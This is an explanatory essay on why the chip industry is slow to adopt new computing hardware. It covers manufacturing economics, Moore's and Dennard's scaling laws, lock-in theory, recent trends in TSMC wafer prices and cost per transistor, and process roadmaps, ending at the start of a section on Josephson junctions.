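# Why the chip industry is slow to build new kinds of computer: manufacturing economics, the slowing of Moore's law, and timelines for new AI hardware

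## How chips are made and paid for, and what lock-in means

A computer chip, or integrated circuit, is an electronic circuit that a factory forms on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Its main parts are transistors, switches so small that a large processor can hold more than a hundred billion of them. Almost every processor uses the same method of building logic, CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), in which silicon transistors work in pairs. When one conducts, the other blocks, so little current flows except while the circuit is switching.

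Engineers have proposed many alternatives to silicon CMOS, including superconducting circuits, circuits that compute with light, and memory cells that also do arithmetic. Some worked in the laboratory and a few reached customers, but none has displaced silicon. Silicon may be the better technology, or sixty years of spending on factories, tools and software may have made it so cheap that a rival cannot get started, even one that would eventually do better. Both explanations may be true, and how much each contributes affects any estimate of when new hardware for artificial intelligence (AI) could arrive.

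### From design to finished chip

Most firms that sell advanced processors own no factory. Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, designs its products and hires a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The largest foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. A foundry builds the factories, called fabs, and develops the process, the sequence of steps that turns a blank wafer into chips. Each generation of a process is called a node and has a name such as "3 nm", which no longer corresponds to the size of any part of the chip.

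Engineers start from the foundry's design kit, a set of rules and models covering details such as how close two wires may run and how fast a transistor switches. The foundry pays to prepare the kit. The design firm pays for nearly everything else at this stage, chiefly its engineers and the specialised software they use to lay out and simulate the circuit. The firm then sends the finished design to the foundry, a step called tape-out. The foundry orders the masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one step of the printing. An advanced chip needs dozens of them, and the design firm normally pays for the set. A mistake found after tape-out can mean new masks and months of delay.

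Brooks compares wafer processing to printing in *The End of Moore's Law*. Machines project light through a mask onto a coated wafer, and further steps deposit, etch or alter material where the pattern allows. This cycle repeats for weeks or months to build up the layers. One wafer carries many copies of the same chip, and small alignment errors or specks of impurity ruin some of them. The share that works is called the yield. Technicians test the chips on the wafer, saw it apart, mount the good chips in packages with electrical connections, and test them again. The foundry or an outside contractor does this work and charges the design firm for it. Customers usually buy whole wafers, so they also pay for the chips that fail.

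This division of labour is fairly recent. Until the 1980s, firms such as Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments both designed and made their chips. *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a market-friendly think tank, traces the change to the rising price of fabs and the spread of standard design tools and kits. A foundry can keep its machines busy by pooling orders from many customers, who pay per wafer instead of bearing the fixed cost of owning a fab. This gives a new firm access to the best factories in the world if its chip uses the standard transistor, but there is no design kit or production line for a different kind of switch.

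### Moore's law as a claim about cost

Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, considered how many components, such as transistors and resistors, it pays to put on one chip. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), he described two opposing effects. In a simple circuit, an extra component costs almost nothing because the piece of silicon and the package stay the same, so cost per component falls nearly in inverse proportion to the number of components. But each extra component also adds a chance of a defect, which lowers the yield (the share of chips that work). Beyond a certain number of components, the lost yield outweighs the saving, and cost per component rises again.

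A model much simpler than real production reproduces the shape of the curve. In this model, a chip costs *c* to make and package, however many components it has. The share of chips with *n* components that work is e^(−n/m), where *m* is larger for a better process. Each working component then costs *c* · e^(n/m) / *n*, which is lowest when *n* equals *m*. As the process improves, the chip with the lowest cost per component has more components.

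In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest on chips with 50 components. Moore (1995) recalled in *1995 SPIE Speech* that the number had been about ten in 1962. In the 1965 article, he projected that it would reach 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965, and 65,000 by 1975. The 1970 chip would therefore have 20 times as many components and cost twice as much as the 1965 chip. Moore based this forecast on very little data. Brooks counts four real data points on the graph behind the projection that the number of components would double every year.

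The forecast still proved accurate. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reported that complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since the earliest integrated circuits. Line widths had shrunk from about 25 micrometres to 5, which by itself would fit 25 times as many components into a given area. Larger chips and tighter layouts accounted for much of the rest of the increase. According to the Computer History Museum, Moore that year lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years, the version most people now call Moore's law.

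In the 1965 article, Moore also expected silicon to predominate at lower frequencies, while gallium arsenide, a rival semiconductor, would matter for microwave circuits. He gave both explanations for silicon's dominance only a few years after the first integrated circuits. Silicon is abundant and fairly cheap, and engineers had already built up a body of technique around silicon and its oxide.

### Dennard scaling

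Shrinking transistors improved their speed and power use as well as lowering their cost. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), Robert Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM proposed reducing every length and voltage by the same factor, while raising the concentration of added impurities in the silicon to match. The electric field inside the transistor then stays the same, and the smaller device behaves like a scale model of the larger one. The group built transistors at one-fifth scale and found that their electrical characteristics closely matched those of the originals once voltage and current were multiplied by five.

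A typical step from one node to the next shrank lengths to about 0.7 of their former size.

| Quantity | Change when lengths and voltages shrink to 0.7 |
|---|---|
| Area of a transistor | 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5 |
| Transistors per unit of area | 1 / 0.5 = 2 |
| Current, and capacitance (the charge a circuit must move per volt) | 0.7 each |
| Switching delay (voltage × capacitance / current) | 0.7 |
| Possible clock rate | 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.4 |
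| Energy per switch (capacitance × voltage²) | 0.7 × 0.7² ≈ 0.34 |
| Power per transistor (energy × clock rate) | 0.34 × 1.4 ≈ 0.5 |
| Power per unit of area | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |

The last row matters most because it means that a chip of the same size could hold twice as many transistors and run them 1.4 times as fast without giving off more heat. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) adds that the chip did not cost more. In practice, however, supply voltages stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s, and heat per unit of area rose.

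Dennard and colleagues also noted two limits to scaling. A wire that shrinks in width, thickness and length has a higher resistance, so a signal takes as long as before to cross it, even though the transistors at either end get faster. Transistors also leak current when they are nominally off, and the voltage needed to limit that leakage does not shrink with the device, which eventually stops designers from lowering voltages further. The rule failed for this second reason around 2005. For three decades before that, buyers could get a faster machine for the same money just by waiting for the next ordinary processor, and anyone selling an unusual computer had to compete with that.

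### Rock's law and the newcomer's sum

Rock's law holds that the cost of a leading-edge chip factory, or fab, rises exponentially with each generation. According to ICLE, such a fab cost a few million dollars in the late 1960s, low billions by the early 2000s, and $10–20 billion or more today in the United States. If the cost rose from $4 million to $15 billion over that period, it doubled about every five years, before adjusting for inflation. A single lithography machine of the newest type costs over $400 million. TSMC has spent roughly 30 to 50 percent of its revenue on buildings and equipment since 2009, including about $36 billion in 2022.

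Large fixed costs favour whoever sells the most. So does the learning curve, the fall in unit cost that comes with cumulative production as workers find the causes of defects and make better use of the machines. A small sum with invented figures shows how the two combine. Suppose that design, masks and software for a chip cost $200 million. Suppose too that making it costs $1,000 apiece over the first 10,000 chips, and that this average falls by a fifth whenever total output doubles. (A fifth is a common textbook rate for manufacturing in general and not a measurement for chips.)

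| Chips made so far | Fixed cost per chip | Average cost of making one | Total per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 | $21,000 |
| 100,000 | $2,000 | $477 | $2,477 |
| 1,000,000 | $200 | $227 | $427 |
| 10,000,000 | $20 | $108 | $128 |

Suppose an established silicon chip is in the bottom row of the table and sells for $128, and a newcomer's better device costs half as much to make as silicon at every point on the curve. With the same $200 million fixed cost, the newcomer's total cost per chip would be $74 at ten million chips, well below silicon's, but $2,238 at 100,000. If it sold at silicon's price throughout, it would break even after about 3.7 million chips. But a new device also needs a manufacturing process and somewhere to run it. With a fixed cost of $10 billion, the low end of the price of a fab, it would break even at about 98 million chips, assuming silicon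 doesn't improve. If the cost of doing the same job on silicon halved twice, which would take about four years under Moore's law, the price to beat would be $32 and the newcomer would have to sell about 580 million chips to break even.

A newcomer that uses the standard process for a new design can break even much more easily, because its wafers come from lines that have already made millions of chips for other customers. If its chip costs $54 to make from the start, it breaks even after 2.7 million chips. Its next design can also use each improvement in the standard process.

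This calculation assumes that buyers will pay no more for a new kind of chip than for a silicon one. If the new chip can do something no ordinary chip can, some customers will pay $2,500 for it, and 100,000 sales are then enough.

### Lock-in and its critics

Economists use the term lock-in for a state in which past investment makes staying with a technology cheaper than switching, even to one that might eventually do better. The standard model comes from W. Brian Arthur. His *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) considers technologies that improve as more people adopt them. The economy can then settle on one that may not be the best, that nobody could have predicted from supply and demand, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies cannot easily dislodge. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), includes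 gallium arsenide and silicon among its examples of competing technologies.

In the model, adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer technology A and half prefer B, but either technology becomes more valuable to new adopters as more people adopt it. Puffert's *Path Dependence* uses Arthur's figures, in which a person's preferred technology starts with a payoff of 10 and the other with 8, and every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff. The lead shifts back and forth at random until it exceeds 20 adoptions. After that, even people who prefer the other technology do better to choose the leading one, so everyone does, and the winner depends on who happened to arrive early.

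Arthur also gives an example in which the worse technology wins. The value of adopting technology A starts at 10 and rises by 1 with every ten adoptions of A, while the value of adopting B starts at 4 and rises by 3 with every ten adoptions of B. B is the better choice if many people adopt it, but the first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so no one adopts B.

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) used the typewriter keyboard to explain what makes lock-in last, and named three conditions. The first is technical interrelatedness, meaning that a keyboard is worth more if typists have learned its layout. The second is economies of scale, since the whole system of machines, typists and schools gets cheaper as one layout spreads. The third is investment that people cannot easily undo, here the typists' training. Typists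 could not change their habits, so makers changed their machines, which they could do cheaply. All three conditions have counterparts in chips. Design kits, design software and programs fit particular processes and processors, higher volume lowers cost, and a fab is worth little for any other purpose, while its engineers' skill is in silicon.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have disputed both the keyboard story and the conclusion drawn from it. Their paper *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to its best-known rival, the Dvorak layout. Their theoretical objection, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, matters more for chips. They point out that past choices can keep an economy on its course without doing any harm, and that a choice can turn out badly even though nobody could have known better at the time. Markets fail only where people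 knew of a better, feasible course and did not take it. A firm is behaving sensibly if it keeps an old plant because running it costs less than building and running a new one. So the industry's slowness to leave silicon does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong.

They add that a better technology often has an owner, who can sell below cost at first and earn the money back later. If each payoff in Arthur's example holds for ten adopters, B's owner would at the very start have to pay the first ten adopters 6 each and the next ten 3 each, 90 in all, after which B can at least match A unaided. The total rises to 260 once fifty people have adopted A, and to 450 after ninety. This remedy therefore works best early, when people know least about which technology will turn out better. Arthur's figures also support the critics' main point. After fifty adoptions of A, switching to B raises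 the total payoff only if more than 120 further adopters are still to come. With fewer, staying with A is the efficient choice, even though B would have been better from the start.

Puffert replies for the other side that real cases of lock-in usually involve poor foresight, so no remedy was available when it would have been cheap. That is fair, but it implies that most of these cases are not market failures in the critics' sense. A later paper by David raises a difficulty for both camps, which is that judging the cost of lock-in requires estimating what would have happened without it. For chips, that means guessing what gallium arsenide or superconducting logic would be like after sixty years of funding at silicon's level, and nobody can do that with much confidence. It is easier to check whether new technologies had owners who could support them through early losses. IBM backed a superconducting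 computer and Intel backed a new kind of memory, and both companies could afford to lose money for years.

In Arthur's 1983 model, if the gains from adoption run out and each technology levels off, two technologies can share a market instead of one inevitably winning. Whether silicon has reached that stage depends on how much its improvement has slowed.

### Three kinds of novelty

"New hardware" covers changes of very different size, and the economics above makes a different prediction for each.

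A new architecture keeps the standard transistor and changes how computing units, memory and connections fit together. Its maker can rent a foundry's process, so manufacturing should cause little delay. The obstacles are software and the fixed cost of design. Prytkova and Vannuccini (2020), in *On the Basis of Brain*, argue that a new circuit needs markets large enough to repay its cost, and that hardware and software makers spent decades fitting their products to conventional processors, which carry out instructions one after another. Brooks also blames Moore's law itself, because ordinary chips improved so fast that departing from them was seldom worth the risk, with graphics processors the great exception. The claim to test is that a new architecture can reach customers within a few years, and that it lasts if sales cover the cost of design and software before ordinary chips catch up.

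A new process step changes one part of manufacturing, such as the light source that prints the patterns or the size of the wafer, and leaves the rest in place. Foundries and toolmakers pay for it, and every chip designer can benefit. The claim here is that the industry will accept even a very expensive change if it keeps existing fabs, kits and skills useful, and that the delay comes from difficult engineering and disputes over who should pay.

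A new device replaces the transistor or the memory cell itself. It needs its own manufacturing process and design kit, and its makers have to lower its cost through production experience while silicon also gets cheaper. The lock-in claim is that the accumulated investment in silicon delays such a device by decades or keeps it out of general computing altogether. This is the strongest of the claims and the easiest to defend with evidence that does not support it. A device that could not be made reliably at any volume, or that ran too hot, failed because of its physics and would have failed without lock-in.

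## The standard silicon process since 2005: what still improves and what has stopped

Until around 2005, the speed, density, cost and energy use of silicon chips improved together. Since then, some have levelled off while others have kept improving, and much of the disagreement over whether Moore's law has ended is between people looking at different measures.

### Clock speed and single-processor performance

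Clock speed was the first to stop improving. According to the National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012), the power drawn by the best microprocessors rose from 5–10 watts in 1990 to 100–150 watts in 2004, then stopped rising because cooling could not keep up. The underlying problem was the leakage that ended Dennard scaling. By the 90 nm generation, the insulating layer beneath the gate (the electrode that turns a transistor on and off) had become so thin that current was also escaping through it. Designers compromised by accepting leakage of about 30 percent of a chip's power.

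Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) uses an Intel server chip that runs at 2.6 to 3.5 gigahertz as its typical processor. Some desktop chips have since passed 6 gigahertz in short bursts. If clock rates had kept rising 1.4-fold every two years, they would have reached about 40 gigahertz by 2018.

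Growth in single-processor performance slowed less than growth in clock speed. On SPECint, a widely used set of test programs, Thompson and Spanuth report gains of 52 percent a year from 1985 to 2005 and 22 percent a year afterwards. A tenfold gain takes five and a half years at the first rate and nearly twelve at the second. Part of the remaining gain came from designs that carry out several of a program's instructions at once. The National Research Council estimated that each such improvement added 10 to 20 percent to performance, which amounted to less than 10 percent a year.

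Manufacturers put most of the extra transistors into additional processors, called cores, on the same chip. Extra cores help only if a program can divide its work among them. A program in which 5 percent of the work must run in sequence runs about nine times faster on 16 cores, and no number of cores can make it more than 20 times faster. Before 2005, existing software ran faster on each new chip without changes. After that, programmers had to rewrite it to get most of the benefit, which weakened one of the main reasons for staying with ordinary processors.

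### Logic density and SRAM

Transistor density kept improving for much longer. A reader's comment under Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer* gives about 14 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's 28 nm process and about 300 million for its 3 nm process. SiliconExpert's *TSMC’s New 3nm Chip Wafers Priced at $20,000*, from a company that sells data on electronic parts, gives the same figure for 3 nm and dates the process to 2022. TSMC began mass production at 28 nm around 2012, so density doubled about every 2.3 years. These figures are for tightly packed logic, and real chips are less dense, but the rate is close to the doubling every two years that Moore predicted in 1975.

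The next two steps are much smaller. TSMC's 2 nm process, N2, went into volume production in the last quarter of 2025 (郑 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Cost $30,000 Each*, an article on the small website Live in the Future, puts its density gain over 3 nm at 15 to 23 percent. TSMC promises that A14, due in 2028, will raise logic density by just over 20 percent more, according to TechNode (2025), a news site that covers Chinese technology. Together the two steps would raise density by 40 to 50 percent in six years, whereas doubling every two years would have raised it eightfold. At the new pace, density takes more than a decade to double.

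Much of the engineering effort now goes into the transistor's shape. At 2 nm, TSMC changed to a design called gate-all-around, in which the current flows through a channel of stacked horizontal sheets and the gate surrounds each sheet. This reduces leakage and lets more current through when the transistor is on. The channel is still silicon and the transistors still work in CMOS pairs, so as far as lock-in is concerned, gate-all-around is a new process step rather than a new device.

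SRAM, the fast memory on the processor, stopped shrinking before logic slowed. The smallest SRAM cell in TSMC's 2 nm process covers 0.021 square micrometres, the same as in its 5 nm process of 2020. Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028* relays a report that TSMC is aiming for less than 0.017 square micrometres in its A14 process, which would make the cell over 19 percent smaller. If TSMC achieves this, a square millimetre will hold about 59 million cells instead of 48 million, not counting the space taken by the circuits that read and write them.

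SRAM takes up a large part of most processors, so chips cost more when its memory cells don't shrink. If a chip that is half logic and half SRAM by area moves to a process with twice the logic density and the same SRAM cell, its area falls by only a quarter. If the new wafer costs 50 percent more, the chip costs 12.5 percent more, even though each logic transistor is cheaper.

### Energy per operation

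Energy efficiency still improves with each new process, but by much less than it did under Dennard scaling. A chip that runs at the same speed on less power uses less energy per operation, so TSMC's projections for A14 allow a direct comparison with Dennard scaling.

| | One step of ideal Dennard scaling | A14 compared with N2 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 times as many | just over 1.2 times as many |
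| Speed | 1.4 times as fast | up to 1.15 times as fast at the same power |
| Energy per operation | 66% less | up to 30% less at the same speed |

Under Dennard scaling, designers got the gains in the second and third rows together. Today they have to choose between them or take part of each. N2 and A14 are also more than two years apart. At that rate, energy per operation halves every five or six years, compared with about every fifteen months under ideal Dennard scaling.

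Some of the expected gain comes from rearranging parts other than the transistor. TSMC's A16 process will put the power supply wires on the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. PhoneArena reports that this could make chips 8 to 10 percent faster, or cut their power use by 15 to 20 percent at the same speed.

### Cost per transistor since 28 nm

Moore's original argument was about the cost of transistors, and there is conflicting evidence about whether that cost is still falling. Zvi Or-Bach argued in 2014 that it had stopped falling at 28 nm. He had a financial interest in that conclusion, because his company, MonolithIC 3D, sold a way of stacking circuits as an alternative to shrinking them. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that Milind Shah of Google later presented the same conclusion at an industry conference. Shah compared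 the cost of 100 million gates (small groups of transistors that each perform one logical operation) on successive processes and found that it had been flat or rising since 28 nm. Before that, each generation had cut the cost by about 30%.

Several others in the industry agreed. Thompson and Spanuth cite Samsung and the consultancy IC Knowledge as saying that cost per transistor had begun to rise, and Qualcomm as suggesting that 28 nm might remain the cheapest process. A reader of Tom's Hardware quotes Eben Upton, who makes the low-cost Raspberry Pi computer, as saying much the same in 2019.

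Reported wafer prices are hard to reconcile with this. Notebookcheck's *TSMC 3nm wafer costs surge to $18,000* cites Ben Bajarin, head of the market-research firm Creative Strategies, for prices of $5,000 at 28 nm and $18,000 at 3 nm. The price rose 3.6-fold while transistor density rose about 21-fold, so a transistor should cost about a sixth as much at 3 nm as at 28 nm. This is a best case because it assumes that the densest logic fills the whole wafer and that every chip works.

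Real products show a smaller fall in cost per transistor. Nvidia's GM200 graphics chip of 2015, made at 28 nm, and its AD102 of 2022, made on a 5 nm-class process, both cover about 600 square millimetres, but the AD102 has nearly ten times as many transistors. SiliconExpert lists a 5 nm wafer at $16,000, which is 3.2 times the 28 nm price, so each transistor cost about a third as much. Poor yield could cancel that gain only if the share of working chips had also fallen to a third of its earlier level, which is unlikely for a process two years into production. At the old rate, which multiplied the cost by 0.7 each generation, four generations would have cut it to about a quarter and five to about a sixth. On these figures, the cost kept falling after 28 nm, but more slowly. Shah's chart shows costs only relative to 28 nm, so it is hard to tell why it disagrees with these figures.

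Wafer prices also exclude the cost of design. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, points out that this fixed cost has grown so much for the newest process that a product must sell in ever larger numbers before moving to it lowers the cost per transistor. The firm expected many companies to stay on 5 nm for years, and others to make only the computing part of a product at 3 nm while keeping SRAM and analogue circuits on older, cheaper processes. Such a product combines several smaller chips, called chiplets, in one package. AMD and Intel already sell such processors, but Tom's Hardware notes that they tend to use more power than a single chip and need expensive packaging.

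### What a 2 nm transistor costs

In October 2025, EE Times, an electronics trade publication, predicted that cost per transistor would rise at 2 nm, the first increase with a major change of process. The argument, carried by Design & Reuse, assumes that a 3 nm wafer costs $20,000 and a 2 nm wafer $30,000 or more. The same month, TechNode (2025) also reported $30,000 for 2 nm, but an average of $25,000 to $27,000 for 3 nm. TSMC does not publish its prices, which vary by customer.

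The change in cost per transistor is the ratio of the two wafer prices divided by the gain in density. The results below assume that a 2 nm wafer costs $30,000.

| Assumed price of a 3 nm wafer | Density up 15% | Density up 23% |
|---|---|---|
| $18,000 | +45% | +36% |
| $20,000 | +30% | +22% |
| $25,000 | +4% | −2% |
| $27,000 | −3% | −10% |

So whether shrinking has begun to make transistors more expensive depends mostly on what a 3 nm wafer cost. The $20,000 figure comes from a DigiTimes report from around the launch of 3 nm, which Tom's Hardware described in *TSMC Will Reportedly Charge $20,000 Per 3nm Wafer*, and later articles repeated it. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) gives both accounts of the price rise. A rise of 10 to 20 percent is about the same as the gain in density, so cost per transistor would hardly change.

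TSMC's accounts allow a rough check. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, and 3 nm brought in 33 percent of its wafer revenue, according to 黃 (2026), in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) gives TSMC's 3 nm capacity in the previous quarter as 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month. If TSMC sold that many, and 15 percent of its revenue came from packaging and other services, the average 3 nm wafer sold for $25,000 to $27,000. At $20,000 a wafer, TSMC would have had to sell about 218,000 a month to earn the same revenue. This supports the higher price, though more firmly for 2026 than for 2025, because TSMC raised its prices in between. Most likely, a transistor cost buyers about the same at 2 nm as at 3 nm when 2 nm was launched.

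These are buyers' costs, and TSMC's own costs are much lower. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 59.5 percent a year earlier. At the 66.4 percent average, a $30,000 wafer costs TSMC about $10,100 to make. At the 53 percent margin PhoneArena gives as the company's 2025 target, the same wafer would sell for about $21,400. Much of the recent price rise is therefore profit. TSMC can charge more because demand for AI chips exceeds what it can make. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) describes plans to raise prices on advanced processes by 5 to 10 percent in 2027. Makers of AI and other high-performance chips who want more wafers than they first ordered would pay another 10 to 15 percent.

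Production costs have also risen. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that equipping a fab for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at 5 nm and costs $28–30 billion at 2 nm. Over five years of full use, the equipment alone costs $5,300 a wafer at 5 nm and $9,300 to $10,000 at 2 nm, before materials, wages or electricity. A 2 nm wafer must therefore cost TSMC well over $10,100 to make. That fits the explanation in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) that growing 2 nm shipments pulled the margin down from the quarter before. Equipment cost per transistor rose by roughly 10 to 25 percent between 5 nm and 2 nm, based on SiliconExpert's highest density for 5 nm. TSMC could lower its wafer prices, but that would not reverse this increase.

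Bajarin also says that manufacturers reused 60 to 70 percent of their equipment at the last major change of process, and that this share is now collapsing. Gate-all-around transistors and power wiring on the back of the wafer make many existing machines obsolete. If each new generation needs mostly new machines, sixty years of accumulated investment protect silicon less, although design software and engineers' experience still carry over.

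In Bajarin's model, a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 at 5 nm and about $11 at A16, where the estimate ranges from the high single digits to the low teens. He is more confident that the cost is rising than he is of the exact figures. The model takes wafer prices as an input, so it measures what chip designers pay, including TSMC's profit. It also depends on rumoured prices. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* is cautious about the $45,000 figure. If that figure is right, density would have to rise by half from 2 nm to A16 to keep the cost per transistor the same.

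A flat cost per transistor helps anyone trying to replace silicon. With it, the hypothetical newcomer with a $10 billion fixed cost would break even at 98 million chips instead of 580 million. The 98 million figure is too optimistic, because designers can still get more computing out of the same number of transistors.

### Has Moore's law slowed?

Moore's 1965 definition of the law was based on cost per component. By that definition, Or-Bach and Shah's work implies that the law ended around 2012, while judging by the wafer prices, it slowed then and stalled at 2 nm. People who deny that it has ended usually cite density, which stayed near its trend for about fifty years. They add that engineers have predicted the end many times and have been wrong each time.

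Density did keep roughly to its trend until 3 nm, and pessimists have been wrong before. In 2018, many of the experts whom Thompson and Spanuth interviewed doubted that it would pay to go beyond 7 nm, yet by the third quarter of 2026, processes more advanced than 7 nm brought in 69 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue. But the density data predate 2 nm, and TSMC is now targeting a density gain of about a fifth for A14. The experts' mistaken doubts in 2018 are weak evidence against a slowdown that the leading manufacturer has put in its plans.

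Even where density rises, it may be of limited use if energy efficiency doesn't keep up. The National Research Council describes "dark silicon", chips on which only a fraction of the transistors can be on at one time without exceeding the power limit. Designers can partly get around this by running more computing units at a lower speed and voltage. Suppose a new process fits 1.5 times as many units on a chip but saves no energy. Running them 20 percent slower might allow a voltage 10 percent lower. Each unit would then use 0.8 × 0.9² ≈ 0.65 of its former power, and the whole chip would do 1.2 times the work on slightly less power than before. This works for calculations that divide easily among many units, as those in AI do, but not for programs that must run in sequence. It is also limited because transistors stop working reliably if the voltage is too low.

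A third way to measure progress is by what buyers get for their money. Using the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' quality-adjusted price index for microprocessors, Thompson and Spanuth found that performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year in 2000–2004, 29 percent in 2004–2008 and 8 percent in 2008–2013. David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2017) that official indexes understated the later gains. An index that tracks the price of each model can understate gains if sellers change how they set prices. It records the improvement when a maker halves the price of last year's chip because a new one is twice as fast, but it may record nothing if the maker leaves the old price alone and customers move to the new chip.

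Thompson and Spanuth's own figures suggest that Byrne and his co-authors are right. If the performance of a single processor rose 22 percent a year while performance per dollar rose only 8 percent, prices must have climbed about 13 percent a year, even before counting the extra cores. Intel said it was raising its average prices, but an increase that large for five years running is hard to believe. Improvement did slow after 2004, but probably by less than the fall from 48 to 8 percent suggests. This also weakens the case for replacing general-purpose processors with specialised ones, since Thompson and Spanuth use the 8 percent figure to estimate when switching is worthwhile.

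### From twenty-five manufacturers to three

Rising fixed costs have driven most manufacturers out of leading-edge chipmaking. Thompson and Spanuth count 25 companies with a leading-edge fab in 2002–2003 and four in 2014–2016: Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries. GlobalFoundries gave up its next process in 2018, which left three. The price of a leading-edge fab had risen 11 percent a year for 25 years, to about $7 billion. Fab and process development costs together rose 13 percent a year, while the chip market grew only about 5 percent. At those rates, fixed costs double relative to revenue every nine or ten years. The remaining companies coped by taking over the sales of those that left.

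Thompson and Spanuth projected that if the existing trend continued, the market would support only one leading-edge manufacturer by some point between 2026 and 2032, and a fab for each new process would cost as much as the whole industry earned in a year. They argued that the trend could not continue, and that within about ten years manufacturers would have to introduce new processes much more slowly.

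Eight years later, three companies still compete at the leading edge, and a fourth, Rapidus of Japan, is trying to join them. Wang (2026), in *AI demand pushes TSMC, Samsung to raise foundry prices*, reports that Rapidus aims to undercut the established foundries at 2 nm. New processes still arrive, but the gap between TSMC's main ones has grown to around three years. The projection was about right on costs. Growth of 11% a year from $7 billion in 2017 gives about $18 billion in 2026, and Tom's Hardware puts a leading-edge fab at $20–30 billion.

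The projection was wrong about revenue. TSMC's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 41 percent higher in dollars than a year earlier, mostly because of AI. It spent $13.8 billion on buildings and equipment that quarter, about 30 percent of revenue, which is at the bottom of its range since 2009. Bajarin thinks that without AI, the end of falling transistor costs would have forced a much broader pause. So the economics that Thompson and Spanuth described may return if spending on AI falls.

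In one respect the industry is already close to what they projected. TSMC held 70.3 percent of the contract chip market in the second quarter of 2025, and Samsung, the next largest, held 7.3 percent, according to PhoneArena. Some customers are now looking elsewhere because of high prices and a shortage of capacity. 金融界's *再涨价！消息称台积电先进晶圆价格2027Q1拟计划再上调6%~8%* (2026) says that Samsung hopes to win orders from companies such as Qualcomm and AMD if it can raise the yield of its second 2 nm process above 70 percent. Tesla and SpaceX have started their own chip-making project, TeraFab, and are discussing a partnership with TSMC, whose chairman insists that TSMC must run any shared factory.

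Because the industry has consolidated, very few companies could make a new device at leading-edge scale. TSMC can sell every standard wafer it produces at a 66 percent margin, so it would give up a lot of profit by using part of a fab for an unproven process.

### The roadmap to 2038

TSMC announced A14 in April 2025 and released version 0.9 of the design kit in November 2026. *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026) describes the release as a sign that the process is broadly ready for designers to use. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports from TSMC's October earnings call that trial production will begin in 2027 and volume production in 2028. More customers were developing A14 chips than had been developing N2 chips at the same stage. So even for a design that uses the standard process, volume production starts more than a year after the design kit is nearly finished.

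TSMC now runs separate schedules for phones and for AI. Bits&Chips reports that processes for AI and other high-performance computing will arrive every two years, with A16 in 2027 and A12 in 2029. Both put the power wiring on the back of the wafer. A13, a derivative of A14 meant mainly for consumer devices, is also due in 2029. These dates can change, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that A16 has already been delayed a year from 2026.

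Plans for after 2030 come from research laboratories. Imec, a Belgian centre that develops chip technology with the main manufacturers, published a roadmap in 2026 that runs to a "0.3 nm" process in 2038. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) reports that a new structure, the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), becomes viable at 0.7 nm. A CFET stacks the two transistors of a CMOS pair instead of placing them side by side, so the pair takes up less of the wafer even if neither transistor gets smaller. Imec therefore gives more weight to the size of the whole cell, the small block of transistors from which designers build logic. A laboratory's roadmap shows what its engineers think they can make work, but gives little indication of what a transistor will cost in 2038 or whether anyone will pay for the fab.

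## Josephson junctions and gallium arsenide: rival devices that silicon outran

In the 1970s and 1980s, many engineers thought that silicon might be replaced in the fastest computers by either the Josephson junction, a superconducting switch that works only at very low temperatures, or the gallium arsenide transistor. Both switched faster than the silicon devices of their day and had well-funded backers, but neither lasted in computing. Silicon's head start may not fully explain why they failed, because each also had physical weaknesses.

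### How a Josephson junction switches

A superconductor carries current without resistance when cold enough, which for the metals in these circuits means within about ten degrees of absolute zero. In 1962 Brian Josephson, a graduate student at Cambridge, predicted that current could also flow without resistance between two superconductors separated by a very thin insulating layer. This works only up to a limit called the critical current, above which a voltage appears across the junction. Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen (2012) give this voltage as about 3 millivolts in *Superconductivity at IBM*, a review by veterans of the company's research.

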